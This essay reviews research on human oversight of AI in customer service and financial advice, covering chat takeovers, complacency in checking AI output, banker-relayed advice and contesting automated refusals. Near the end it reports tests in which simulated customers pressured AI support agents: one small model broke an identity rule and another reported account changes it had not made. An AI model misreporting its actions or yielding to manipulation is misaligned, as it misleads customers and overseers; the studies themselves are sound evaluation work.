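An example chat in the paper shows a worker taking over well from an AI agent. A customer had paid 653 for a product, received a refund of 598 and asked why. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker took over only after the customer rejected this answer and kept asking where the money was. The worker found that the refund had left out a service fee and refunded the rest.

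The chats that nobody took over are harder to interpret. Their ratings fell almost as much as those of emotional escalations, although no more customers than usual came back. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the AI communicated. Alternatively, some of these chats may have gone wrong without anyone noticing, and the customers may have given up.

### Taking over late

After an emotional escalation, workers put in less effort. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation and 9.9 when they had stepped in themselves. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to rate what workers wrote after taking over. In its ratings, workers took the initiative in 44% of emotional escalations, compared with 57% or 58% of the other chats. They also asked for less information and their solutions were less specific, but they showed about as much empathy.

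Wang and colleagues attribute this to timing. Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, when the customer was already upset, whereas technical and worker-initiated ones came earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation and stopped trying, a response psychologists call learned helplessness. These chats ran longer than similar ones and more of the customers came back, so there was evidently still something to solve, though a worker who arrives late may also have less left to ask.

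The experiment does not establish how much an earlier takeover would have helped, because the researchers did not randomize its timing. They matched chats on the kind of problem, the worker's record and the tone of the customer's first message, but could not match on whether the customer would later become angry. Everyone in the emotional group had shown signs of frustration or doubt, while many of the customers they were matched with presumably never did. Some of the 0.93-point difference in ratings therefore reflects which customers were in that group. Supervisors may also have chosen to step into chats they thought they could save.

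The system is also old. Alibaba developed it in May 2024, tested it three months later, and considered fewer than one in ten chats suitable for it. A current model would probably need a person's help much less than 65% of the time. How workers treat angry customers passed to them by an AI is less likely to have changed.

### Time and pay

Five months after the first Alibaba experiment, the company surveyed employees who had used the assistant. Of the 834 who replied, 67% said they tended to follow it in busy periods and 9% in quiet ones. In the experiment's logs, however, the same employee used suggestions slightly less often when handling more chats at once, by about 0.6 percentage points for each extra chat. Even if busy employees send fewer suggestions, they may also check them less, which would be worrying, but neither the survey nor the logs can show whether they do.

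Employees took 6 to 8 seconds on average to decide what to do with a suggestion. That is long enough to read a couple of lines and compare them with the customer's latest message, but probably not to look through an order history or a returns policy.

Time spent checking can also cost the employee money. In the supervision experiment, Alibaba paid workers by the number of chats. It multiplied this pay by a quality bonus for chats outside the AI's scope, but apparently not for chats the AI could handle. A supervisor therefore had little to gain from spending ten extra minutes with an angry customer.

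Employees can have much less to gain from checking than customers do. In an invented example, an employee earns 60p for an eight-minute chat, so a one-minute check costs 7.5p in lost earnings. If a mistake would cost the employee £1 in bonus, checking makes financial sense only when the chance of a mistake is above 7.5%. If a mistake costs the employee nothing, checking always loses them money. For a customer with a £40 refund at stake, the same check would be worthwhile at any chance above about 0.2%.

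Pay cannot explain why workers tried less after emotional escalations in particular, because the same pay rule covered all the chats they took over from the AI. But it may help explain why they focused more on their other chats. Workers with the AI agent switched away from those chats less often, and ratings for them rose by 0.09 points. Wang and colleagues credit the lighter workload, but good service in those chats also earned a bonus. Customers whom Alibaba routed to the AI gave lower ratings, those who reached a person directly gave slightly higher ones, and the average across all chats did not clearly change.

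### Accountability

Employees may check AI output more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. Le and Kunz tested this in *When humans stop thinking*, a study of "AI complacency", which means knowingly neglecting to check AI output. In six experiments, 1,370 participants imagined doing service jobs with an AI assistant. The researchers told some to check its output thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, and told others that a basic check was enough and no manager would look.

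In one experiment, 160 retail workers read customer reviews and then an AI summary of them. The summary included a claim that customers liked the choice of colours, though no review mentioned colours. Participants who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and those who reported more complacency were more likely to accept the summary.

The effect was small. The instructions changed how accountable people felt by 1.16 points on a seven-point scale. By Le and Kunz's estimates, a drop of that size would increase complacency enough to raise the chance of accepting the wrong summary from 50% to about 53%. In the three experiments that recorded whether people accepted wrong output, feeling less accountable had no significant effect beyond this indirect one. The main analyses also use participants' self-reported accountability instead of the instructions they received, so they lose much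 of the benefit of random assignment. People who feel responsible for their work may be more careful in general.

The other experiments suggest when accountability matters more. In one, participants processed a refund for an electronics shop, and the AI's report left out the customer's mention of a missing charger. Participants who felt less accountable tended to be more complacent, and this link was strongest when the refund procedure was complicated and they also had other urgent work. In another, about clinic scheduling, complacent participants were less willing to check the AI's output when the job depended on a team, perhaps because they expected someone else to notice mistakes.

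Whether employees check AI output may also depend on what they are accountable for. In a warranty case, a diagnostic report pointed to a fault inside a television, but the AI drafted a letter blaming the customer's power supply. Some participants learned that their employer would judge them on whether they followed the claims procedure, others on results such as customer satisfaction. More complacent participants tended to trust wrong AI output more, but only when they were judged on procedure. Employees who are required to tick a box marked "AI output reviewed" may therefore tick it without checking the output.

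These jobs were imaginary, so no real customer could lose a refund. Real consequences may have a stronger effect. Payment and immediate feedback made people more careful in Shaw and Nave's reasoning test, but a Taobao employee would rarely learn that a customer had believed a wrong answer and left.

### The timing of the handover

A company could set its software to alert supervisors sooner, before customers become angry. But this would also interrupt chats that the AI would have completed without human help, and such chats took about half as long as similar chats with a person. With more alerts, supervisors would also have less time for each one.

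Wang and colleagues discuss using specialists who only supervise the AI. These specialists might notice trouble earlier and be more prepared to step in. However, they would deal mainly with customers the AI had already frustrated, and could gradually lose the knowledge of ordinary cases that lets them recognise a wrong answer. Workers who supervise the AI while serving their own customers keep that knowledge but have to divide their attention. The experiment tested only this mixed role, which Alibaba extended to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

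## Whether a human adviser makes consumers follow AI advice more

When an employee passes on AI advice, the consumer may be more willing to follow it because they know a person was involved in producing it, even if that person did nothing to improve it. The most direct test is the savings-bank experiment by Yang and colleagues.

### The savings-bank experiment

To produce the advice, the researchers first trained a non-generative neural network on about a million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would default. Then 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, before and after seeing the model's risk ratings. Their final recommendations matched the model's 70% of the time and were about as accurate as the model's.

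In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited customers at two branches of a large German savings bank, and 130 of them entered the analysis. For each of ten real loans, a customer had €100 to invest or keep, and decided once before seeing advice and once after. A lottery selected some customers to receive the result of one decision. The advice was a recommendation to invest or not, with a risk rating. The researchers randomly assigned customers to three groups:

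- 45 received the model's advice and knew that it came from an AI.
- 42 received joint advice, which was the recommendation that bankers had most often made for that loan after seeing the model's rating. They read that a bank manager had worked with an AI and made the final decision.
- 43 received the same joint advice, but read only about the bank manager.

By the researchers' main estimate, customers followed advice from a bank manager and an AI together 15.5 percentage points more often than advice from the AI alone. Customers who read only about the bank manager followed the advice about as often as those who also knew about the AI.

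The AI-only and joint advice were identical for four of the ten loans. The table shows how often customers' decisions matched the advice on those loans.

| | AI-only advice | Joint advice |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the advice | 68.9% | 65.5% |
| After seeing the advice | 68.3% | 79.2% |

On these loans, advice from the AI alone did not increase overall agreement with its recommendations, but the same advice from a banker who had used the AI raised agreement by nearly 14 points.

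The advice on all four loans was right. The 15.5-point estimate depends almost entirely on these loans, because the regression gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline and so can compare the groups directly only where they received the same advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a banker's involvement reduces under-reliance, but it provides almost no evidence about over-reliance.

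The effect was 21.3 points for loans the adviser had rated as riskier. For the others it was 9.4 points, which could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues think people rely more on a human adviser when they are uncertain. But the two riskier loans with identical advice were the two that customers were told to refuse, so bankers may simply be better at talking people out of an investment than into one.

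### What the customers gained

Yang and colleagues report that final payoffs were 44.92% higher with joint advice than with AI-only advice, based on a regression on the logarithm of the payoff plus one. Customers who invested in a loan that defaulted got nothing, and on this scale the difference between nothing and €100 is very large. If the researchers had measured payoffs in cents instead of euros, the same decisions would have produced a much larger percentage.

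A rough calculation in euros gives a smaller gain. On the four loans with identical advice, following it was worth about €60 more per loan than going against it. If 15.5% more decisions followed the advice, the average gain would be about €9 on each €100.

Over all ten loans, the advice was not clearly worth following, so customers who kept their own decisions were not necessarily making a mistake. The joint and AI-only advice were each right on seven loans, but both told customers to refuse a loan that would have turned €100 into €231, and both recommended one that defaulted. Across the three groups, the average potential payoff fell from €115 per loan before the advice to €111 after it. A customer who followed every joint recommendation would also have averaged €111, and one who followed every AI-only recommendation would have averaged €107. However, payoffs varied less after the advice,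 which a cautious customer might value.

### Why the banker made a difference

Customers who received joint advice also read that the bank manager's commission depended on acting in their interest and that the manager had no reason to mislead them. The AI-only description included no such assurance, and this difference may explain part of the effect.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment that removed this difference. All 87 participants in the analysis saw the same ten recommendations, and the researchers told everyone their adviser was right about 70% of the time. Participants who believed a banker had made the final recommendation followed it 7.1 points more often than those who believed it came from an AI alone. This is less than half the effect at the bank, but the samples are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

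Before telling participants the 70% figure, the researchers asked how accurate they expected each kind of adviser to be. Participants expected joint advice to be the most accurate, with average estimates of 76% for a banker with an AI, 69% for an AI and 65% for a banker. But these expectations did not predict how often they followed the advice, and the banker's involvement still had an effect after the researchers accounted for expectations. At the bank, mentioning the AI as well as the banker had also made no clear difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that people were not responding to a belief that the advice was better.

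The researchers propose that the banker worked as an emotional cue. They measured emotional trust by asking participants to rate statements such as "I feel comfortable about relying on" the adviser. Among participants who had been unsure of their first decisions, the banker's involvement raised this trust, which accounted for an increase of about 4 points in how much they followed the advice. There was no such effect among more confident participants. Emotional trust is also only a partial explanation, because taking it into account for the whole sample only reduced the banker's effect from 7.1 to 5.9 points. Participants also rated their trust after making their final decisions, so some may have felt comfortable because they had already followed the advice.

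If a banker's involvement makes the advice more accurate, customers are right to give it more weight. Here it did not, although customers could not have known that. A customer might also reasonably prefer an adviser who can be held responsible for bad advice, but being accountable does not make an adviser's particular recommendation more likely to be right.

### Human advisers in other services

Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found a similar pattern among clients of Vanguard, an American investment firm. An algorithm managed each client's portfolio, while a human adviser explained it and helped with matters such as tax. The firm assigned advisers according to workload, which made the matching close to random. Clients whose advisers had a good record of keeping clients were about 23% less likely to leave the service in calm markets, and the effect was even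 larger in downturns. The advisers could not change the algorithm's returns, so they must have changed how clients felt about the service or what they believed about it. Since every client had an adviser, the study compares better and worse advisers and does not measure the effect of having one.

Studies of medical advice have produced mixed results. Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, asked 879 Dutch adults to imagine that an app had assessed a mole. Participants rated their trust at 76.9 out of 100 when a dermatologist supervised the AI and 65.7 when the AI worked alone. Supervision also multiplied the odds that they intended to follow the advice by 1.7. But Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that people rated identical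 advice as less reliable and less empathetic when it was labelled "human + AI" than when it was labelled "human". At the bank, by contrast, customers followed joint advice about as often whether or not they knew that the banker had used an AI.

These results are compatible if people trust an AI more when a human is added, but trust a human less when an AI is added. In that case, a clinic that starts to disclose its doctors' use of AI could lose some trust, while an app that adds a doctor could gain some. Both medical studies measured what people said they would do in imagined situations.

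A human adviser may also make less difference when the AI is generative and can hold a conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding. They found the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing, but donations did not differ between people advised by the chatbot, people advised by a person, and people who received no advice.

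People can also follow advice from generative AI when no human adviser is involved. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, showed each of 400 South Korean employees one of two AI-generated portfolios for an imagined pension, one aggressive and one conservative. The gap between the two groups' final choices was about 37% of the gap between the two recommendations. Neither study tested joint advice, so it is unclear how much a banker's involvement would add to the influence of a current chatbot.

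### When the consumer is the human in the loop

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, report that involving participants in an algorithm's decisions made them more willing to use it but made the decisions less accurate. The study had no expert adviser. The closest equivalent at a bank would be an app that lets customers change the AI's decision before it takes effect.

The 292 participants in Switzerland, mostly students, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. They chose to receive estimates from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers had selected nearly identical estimates and told participants that the two sources were equally accurate on average. The estimate became the final answer for 108 participants, while the other 184 could adjust it first.

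Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they could not adjust the estimate, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. The average error was 17.4 percentiles without adjustments and 18.0 with them, an increase of only about 3%. Both differences were statistically significant.

Participants who could adjust the model's estimates did so 63% of the time, so they were not simply approving them. But they adjusted 60% of the estimates with the largest errors, compared with 64% of the rest, and made smaller changes to the worst estimates. Participants saw the same nine facts about each student as the model used, and received no feedback. When those facts made a weak student look strong, both the model and the participant could overestimate the student. A bank customer who knows she is about to lose her job has information that the model lacks, so her adjustments might be more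 useful.

The two experiments are consistent. Yang and colleagues found that people follow advice more when an expert has made the final decision, and Sele and Chugunova found that people choose an algorithm more often when they keep the final decision themselves. In both cases, human involvement made people more willing to accept AI but did not make the result more accurate.

### Good advice and bad advice

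If a banker's involvement makes people more likely to follow both right and wrong advice, it reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, like the blunt reassurance in the refund example, though the two effects may differ in size. When the advice is right 70% of the time, the banker's involvement improves decisions overall as long as the share of wrong advice that people follow rises by less than about 2.3 times (70/30) as much as the share of right advice they follow.

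The size of the errors matters too. If the bank's customers had followed all ten joint recommendations 15.5 points more often, including the three wrong ones, they would have gained less than €2 per loan on average, much less than the €9 on the four loans where the advice was identical and right.

In the online experiment, people may also have followed wrong advice more when a banker was involved. The three loans on which the advice was wrong were all among the six with higher risk ratings, and the banker's effect was larger for those six (8.9 points) than for the four safer loans (3.7 points, which could be due to chance). But the increase for the riskier loans could have come entirely from the three on which the advice was right, and Yang and colleagues do not report results separately for right and wrong advice.

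*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) did vary the quality of the arguments. In the study, 505 Americans rated the logic of comments on news articles, and half the comments contained a fallacy. Each participant saw one authorship label on all the comments, and the comments were the same whatever the label. On a five-point scale, fallacious comments scored 2.53 when the label named an AI as the author and 3.37 when it named a human with AI assistance. Sound comments scored about the same under every label, so naming a human as the author made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. The label "AI with human assistance" had no such effect (2.59), so customers may respond differently to "your adviser, using AI" and "AI, reviewed by an adviser". However, rating a stranger's argument is very different from taking a banker's advice, so these results may not apply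 to bank customers.

Human involvement may also discourage people from checking AI advice. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment, people who learned that a health professional would oversee an AI device had 25% lower odds of wanting a second opinion. If half of patients would otherwise want one, that reduction would lower the share to about 43%. Skipping a second opinion saves time when the professional catches the AI's mistakes, but it leaves patients without another check when the professional misses them.

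An experiment could measure both effects by randomly varying whether each recommendation was right or wrong and, separately, whether it came from an AI alone or from a banker who had used one. Researchers would record customers' first decisions and make everyone the same promises about incentives. In a study that varied the accuracy of AI answers, participants rated even the inaccurate ones about as highly as doctors' answers (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024). But they did not know who had written each answer, so the study could not show how a doctor's name would affect their ratings.

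The results would also show how many errors a banker must catch to make up for the extra trust. Suppose that 30 of 100 AI recommendations are wrong and customers follow half of the wrong ones, so 15 customers are misled. If a banker's involvement raises the share of wrong recommendations that customers follow to 65.5%, the banker must correct at least eight of the 30 errors for fewer customers to be misled than with the AI alone. The bankers who worked with Yang and colleagues' model changed many of its recommendations, but the joint advice that customers saw contained three errors in ten, the same number as the AI's advice.

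## Whether an automated refusal seems harder to overturn when a person delivers it

Customers are more willing to accept AI advice when a banker helps produce it, but a customer who is refused something usually wants the decision changed. Suppose the shop's system applies the wrong time limit to the broken kettle and refuses the refund, and the employee at the counter tells the customer. Whether she asks the shop to overturn the refusal will depend partly on how likely she thinks she is to succeed, and hearing it from the employee could make success seem more or less likely.

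### What "hard to overturn" can mean

The customer may believe that nobody at the shop will change the decision. Or she may believe that somebody could, but not the employee in front of her, in which case she should stop arguing and ask for a manager. How much discretion the employee actually has depends on the shop's rules and software, which the customer cannot see.

The customer can misjudge whether the employee is able to override the system. She may spend ten minutes trying to persuade someone who agrees with her but cannot pay her. Or she may wrongly assume the employee has no say and go home without £40 that she might have got by pointing out the fault.

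A survey question such as "How likely is it that this decision could be changed?" mixes these beliefs. One person might answer "unlikely" because the employee seems unable to change the decision, and another because the shop as a whole seems unwilling to.

### Two opposed predictions

One prediction is that consumers will think an automated refusal is easier to overturn when a person delivers it, because a person can listen to their story, feel sorry for them and make an exception. This can be called the persuasion prediction.

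By contrast, a refusal should seem harder to overturn when it comes from an employee who is only a messenger for the system. The customer sees that even a sympathetic person cannot help, so she concludes that arguing is useless. If a chatbot had refused her, she could still hope that a person would see things differently.

A simple calculation shows where the two part ways. Let *q* be the customer's estimate of the chance that the employee has the authority to change the result, and *s* her estimate of the chance of persuading an employee who has it. She then expects to succeed with this employee with a chance of *qs*. If she thinks a chatbot would reverse its own refusal with a chance of *c*, the employee looks like the better prospect when

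*q* > *c* / *s*

Say *c* is 5% and *s* is 40%, so *q* must be above 12.5%. An employee who says "Let me see what I can do" might raise *q* to 60%, which gives her a 24% chance. One who says "The system won't let me" might lower it to 5%, which gives her a 2% chance, below the 5% she has with the chatbot. If she values the effort of contesting at £4 and the refund is £40, she should try when her chance is above 10%, so she would argue with the first employee and give up on the second.

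Both predictions can therefore be right, but about different employees. They conflict in the ordinary case, where the employee says "I'm afraid it's been refused" without mentioning their own authority. No published experiment appears to have tested that case directly, so the evidence comes from research on related questions.

### Looking for a person after an AI refusal

The best support for the persuasion prediction comes from three experiments in *Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes* (Huang, Suri and Sénécal, 2025). After an unfavourable outcome, people were more likely to switch to a human decision-maker if an AI had made the first decision than if a person had, because they thought a human would be more open to persuasion.

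Part of the difference may simply be that switching to a human gives someone refused by an AI a new kind of decision-maker, while someone refused by a human only gets another human. But the participants' beliefs about persuasion suggest that they wanted more than a second try.

The human in these experiments was also someone to turn to after the refusal. But an employee at the counter delivers the refusal, so the customer may already see that employee as part of it.

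One result from Huang and colleagues favours the messenger prediction. People's preference for switching to a human shrank when firms told them that AI and human decision-makers produced similar outcomes, because they then saw less advantage in trying to persuade a human. An employee who repeats the system's answer gives the customer a similar hint, though from a single case. The situations still differ, since a human who usually agrees with the AI may have full authority to disagree.

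People seek someone out after an automated refusal when they know where to go. INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them* describes a field experiment on 16,399 purchases, averaging about $164, that a company's algorithm had blocked. The usual message said only that the company had blocked the purchase because of "customer-related issues". Every customer who received it contacted customer support. For every seventh blocked purchase, the researchers added that the company blocks such purchases to protect customers' financial well-being, and some of those customers did not contact support.

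A contact rate of 100% is so unusual that it may partly reflect how the company recorded its cases. The customers may also have wanted an explanation more than a reversal. The added sentence gave them no way to check whether the block was a mistake, so if it kept people from calling, some may have accepted a wrong decision.

### Wanting an appeal without expecting to win

People can also want to contest a decision for reasons unrelated to their chances of success. For *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied independently in who made the decision, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and whether a rejected applicant could have a human review the case again.

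People were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it gave them the right to a human review. The effect was about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If people valued the review only for the mistakes it might correct, they should have valued it more when mistakes were three times as common. They may instead have valued it as a sign of respect, or doubted that reviews work well in a firm that makes so many mistakes. So a customer who asks for a manager may not expect the manager to change anything.

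The review was also worth 2.5 points more when a human had taken part in the original decision than when the AI had decided alone. This is weak evidence against the idea that a person's involvement makes a refusal seem final, because applicants who thought it was final would see little use in a further review. But the difference was not significant under an alternative statistical model. The humans in these systems also made the final decision, so none of them merely delivered a decision made by the AI.

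Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who the reviewer was. Similarly, a customer may care more about whether anyone will examine her kettle than about whether she deals with a person.

Xia (2023) asked 295 people to imagine applying for a bank loan. They preferred a bank where a person checked the algorithm's decision beforehand to one where a person heard appeals afterwards. In a second study, with 974 people, prompting them to think analytically moved their preferences towards appeals. A check beforehand can prevent a wrong refusal, but it helps an applicant less than an appeal does once the bank has refused her.

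### How people react to a refusal from a machine

If customers expect a machine to be rigid, they may be less upset when it refuses them. *The rise of chatbots*, a set of six studies in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology*, supports this. CUHK Business School's *AI vs. humans* describes one of the studies, in which 200 university students in south China received gift vouchers from a fictitious company and could ask a chatbot or a human representative for a different gift. All of them ended up with the default gift, but those who had dealt with the chatbot were more accepting of the refusal.

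According to *The rise of chatbots* (2024), people rated the service less negatively after a chatbot's refusal than after a person's, because they had not expected a chatbot to be flexible. This difference disappeared when the agent apologised with emotion. CUHK Business School adds that people found emotional apologies less sincere from chatbots than from humans, while unemotional apologies seemed equally sincere from both.

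These results fit the persuasion prediction because they suggest that customers expect some flexibility from a person and are more disappointed when that person refuses. But the studies measured how people rated the service, and someone who rates it badly may either argue or give up. The studies also do not show whether customers still expect flexibility once an employee says that a system made the decision.

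People may also object less to a machine because it seems to have no motive. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2023) found that people were more likely to accept a worse-than-expected offer, and were more satisfied with it, when it came from an AI than from a person. Participants inferred that the AI had no selfish intentions. They responded more positively to a better-than-expected offer when it came from a person, whom they could credit with kindness.

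The inference about selfishness is often wrong, because the firm chooses what its AI offers and gains as much from a poor deal offered by AI as from one offered by an employee. Garvey and colleagues call this a "blind spot" and ask whether firms should use AI to get past customers' resistance to poor offers. The same worry applies to wrong refusals. The customer with the kettle has a reason to complain if she suspects that an employee is being mean, but she may see a chatbot's refusal as a neutral application of the rules.

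Other experiments give less support to the idea that people accept refusals more readily from a machine. In ten studies by Yalcin, Lim, Puntoni and van Osselaer, people learned that either an algorithm or an employee had accepted or rejected their application, for example for a loan or a membership. They thought less well of the company when an algorithm accepted them than when a person did. For rejections, it mattered less who had decided (Rotterdam School of Management, 2022). People like to take credit for an acceptance, which is easier when a person has judged them. After a rejection they want to blame someone else, and they can blame an algorithm as easily as a person.

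*AI Service Rejection and its Impact on Customer Satisfaction* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse of the chatbot result. Across three experiments, people were generally less satisfied when an AI refused them than when a human did, because they blamed the AI more. The difference disappeared when the refusal seemed to rest on moral grounds. Explaining why the AI had made the decision reduced dissatisfaction more than explaining how.

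People responded better to refusals from AI than to refusals from humans in one set of studies, about the same in another and worse in a third. The kind of request may matter, since being turned down for a loan is more of a judgment of the applicant than being refused a different gift. People's satisfaction with a refusal is a poor substitute for asking them directly whether they think they can get the decision changed.

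### A person who watches and a person who decides

In studies by Yalcin and colleagues, customers still reacted less positively to an algorithm's decision when they were told that a person monitored it. This is probably because the algorithm was still the one judging them, so they could not take full credit for the result. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms?* reports the researchers' advice that employees need to be actively involved, not just observe.

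This finding is easy to misapply to refusals, because the reaction that the human monitor failed to remove was to being accepted. The difference was smaller for rejections to begin with. Still, the study suggests that customers pay attention to what a person in the process does.

In another of the ten studies, when a company did not say who had made a decision, customers assumed that a person had. If an employee at a refund counter says "I'm sorry, we can't refund this" without mentioning the automated system, the customer will probably think that the employee decided, and may argue with someone who has no discretion. Mentioning the system would correct that belief, but unless the employee also says who can change the result, the customer could think that nobody can.

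*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) focuses on decisions that a person and an AI make together. It defines human intervention as action by a person with the competence and authority to change the algorithm's output. By that definition, an employee who can only read out a refusal does not intervene.

They first interviewed 21 people who rented out property to holidaymakers, about an AI system that a city might use to detect illegal rentals. Six said that an AI could not consider their circumstances or let them discuss and argue. One wanted a civil servant who would at least give owners a chance to defend themselves. Another wanted someone who could understand their fears, rather than "someone that will tell me on the phone: yeah, this is not right." This owner apparently saw little value in a person who only delivers the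 verdict.

The researchers then showed 223 people a description of such a system. In one version, the AI decided whether a property was an illegal rental, and the owner received a warning letter on that basis. In the other, a civil servant considered the AI's output and used their own judgment to decide whether to send the letter. People rated the AI and civil servant together as more able and more benevolent than the AI alone. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average benevolence rating was −0.49 for the combination and −1.68 for the AI alone, so participants did not consider either process benevolent.

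People who rated the decision-maker as more able and more honest also rated the process as fairer. Ratings of its benevolence made no clear difference after controlling for the other two. A messenger's sympathy may therefore do little to make the process seem fairer to a customer if the messenger cannot assess her case.

Yurrita and colleagues did not ask whether participants thought they could get the warning withdrawn, but they cite earlier research that attributes people's preference for human decision-makers partly to a belief that humans are easier to convince. They also cite two experiments in which adding a human who only supervised the algorithm made no significant difference to perceived fairness. Those experiments and their own result suggest that people respond more to a person's authority than to their presence, as the calculation with *q* assumes. But this compares different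 studies, and the participants judged how a city treated property owners rather than how a shop treated customers.

### Arguing with a decision that a person and a model share

Whatever people believe, a decision may be harder to argue against when both a person and a model contributed to it. Huang and Grote (2026) make this point briefly in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* before limiting their account to fully automated decisions.

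On this view, a decision is contestable if the person it affects has information that gives her grounds to demand that it be revoked. When a model decides alone, she needs information about an error in its result. When a human decision-maker uses the model's recommendation, she also needs to know how they used it.

Suppose the assistant at the refund counter confuses the two time limits and recommends refusing a refund. The customer finds this out and points to the 60-day rule. The employee may reply that they had noticed the mistake but refused because the kettle looked as if someone had dropped it. The customer has then shown that the recommendation was wrong, but not that the decision was. In another case, the assistant correctly recommends a refund, but the employee misreads the recommendation and refuses. Evidence that the assistant is reliable would then hide the employee's mistake.

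The argument applies when the employee actually makes the decision. If the employee only passes on the result, the customer has only the system's reasons to challenge, so the case is in principle as simple as a fully automated one. In practice it may be harder, because the customer first has to discover that the employee did not decide, and the employee may not know the system's reasons.

Explanations matter here because people can dispute the reasons given. A participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of how people view automated decisions, said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Others said an explanation might show them that they had no reason to appeal. An employee who made the decision can at least give their own reasons, and the customer can respond immediately. This advantage could outweigh the extra complexity that Huang and Grote describe, provided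 the employee is honest about what persuaded them.

Huang and Grote also distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. A receipt and a kettle that does not switch on should be enough to start a review, even if the shop wants to test the kettle before paying. A person at the counter could make it easier to get a review without making the refusal any more likely to be overturned. A customer who is pleased that someone "will look into it" may mistake the review for a better chance of success.

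### Whether AI agents give way under pressure

Customers expect machines to be less flexible than people. Recent tests of AI service agents show how far this expectation is correct, though most use other language models to play the customers.

AI agents can follow a clear rule even when customers push back. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Simulated customers claimed authority, cited sources, said others agreed with them or repeated their demand. Five models never broke the rule. Ministral 3B, a small model, broke it mainly when customers claimed authority.

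Some models that kept to the rule had readily abandoned correct answers under similar pressure in a separate question-answering test. A customer who gets a chatbot to agree that she deserves a refund may therefore still not get one. Ministral 8B even reported changes it had not made, which would leave a customer believing she had succeeded.

Refusing an unverified customer is the right decision, so this test measures resistance to manipulation. It does not show whether the agents would reverse a wrong refusal when a customer gives a good reason. In the question-answering test, where the user was sometimes right, only the two GPT-6 models were good at accepting corrections more readily than false claims.

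AI agents are much less predictable when the policy itself is unclear. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 return requests built around ambiguities in Amazon's policy, such as what counts as "unused condition". Each request could end in one of seven ways, including a full refund, a partial refund, a refusal or a transfer to a person. Four models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, all reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of cases.

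The same model often gave different outcomes for the same request. The researchers ran a sample of the requests three times and compared the runs in pairs. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent, with the same outcome in 69.5% of pairs, and GPT-OSS-120B the least, with 28.6%. For requests like these, a customer who starts a new chat has a fair chance of a different result, although it could be a worse one. A customer who treats a chatbot's refusal as final, because they assume machines apply rules mechanically, would be giving up too soon.

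Simulated customers with more anxious or more outgoing personalities got slightly more favourable results, and agreeable ones did slightly worse. The strongest of these correlations was 0.109, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the rankings. The agent's assigned personality had a clearer effect. In all four models, "direct" agents refused more requests than "very helpful" ones. A shop can therefore make its AI more or less generous by changing its instructions, without telling customers.

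Agents may also offer compensation without changing the decision. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, tested models on complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery firms. The agents often offered compensation before they had understood the complaint, and performed substantially better when they had all the customer's information from the start. In the retail cases, Qwen3-32B offered almost four times as much goodwill money on average as Llama 3.3 70B. The customer with the kettle might receive a £10 goodwill voucher and think her complaint had succeeded, although the shop still owes her £40.

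An agent can seem more open to negotiation without changing its decision. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how models handle emotional users, includes a simulated customer who demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase and threatens to leave bad reviews. The policy allows refunds only within 14 days. One model repeated the policy at every turn and left the customer more upset. A version with additional training acknowledged the customer's feelings, asked what was really wrong and offered a solution within the policy, which the customer accepted.

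Reliability is a further problem. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi et al., 2026) tested agents on 580 tasks, in areas such as banking and retail, with simulated customers who were angry, afraid or otherwise emotional. The best model, GLM-5.3, completed 78.6% of the tasks on average but only 66.5% in all three of its attempts, which implies that it had mixed results on at least about 18% of them. With a different model playing the customers, the best agent averaged 55.9% and succeeded all three times on 32.2%. The tasks were not all refusals, but the results suggest that whether a customer gets what the policy allows can depend on which attempt she happens to get.

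The belief that AI does not give in to pressure is therefore more accurate for clear rules, such as identity checks, than for ambiguous returns. None of these tests put human employees under the same pressure, so it is unknown whether they give in more. In the nearest comparison, from Borkakoty and colleagues, two people judged which outcomes were plausible for ten of the return requests and disagreed substantially. Different employees may well give a customer different answers too, but this does not show that an employee is easier to persuade than a chatbot.

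### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would keep the refusal the same and vary who delivers it. Participants could complete a short task for a £5 bonus, and an automated system would then refuse the bonus under a published rule. Half of the refusals would be wrong, and the participants affected would have the information to show it. Half of the participants would hear from a chatbot and half from a person, in the same words and after the same wait.

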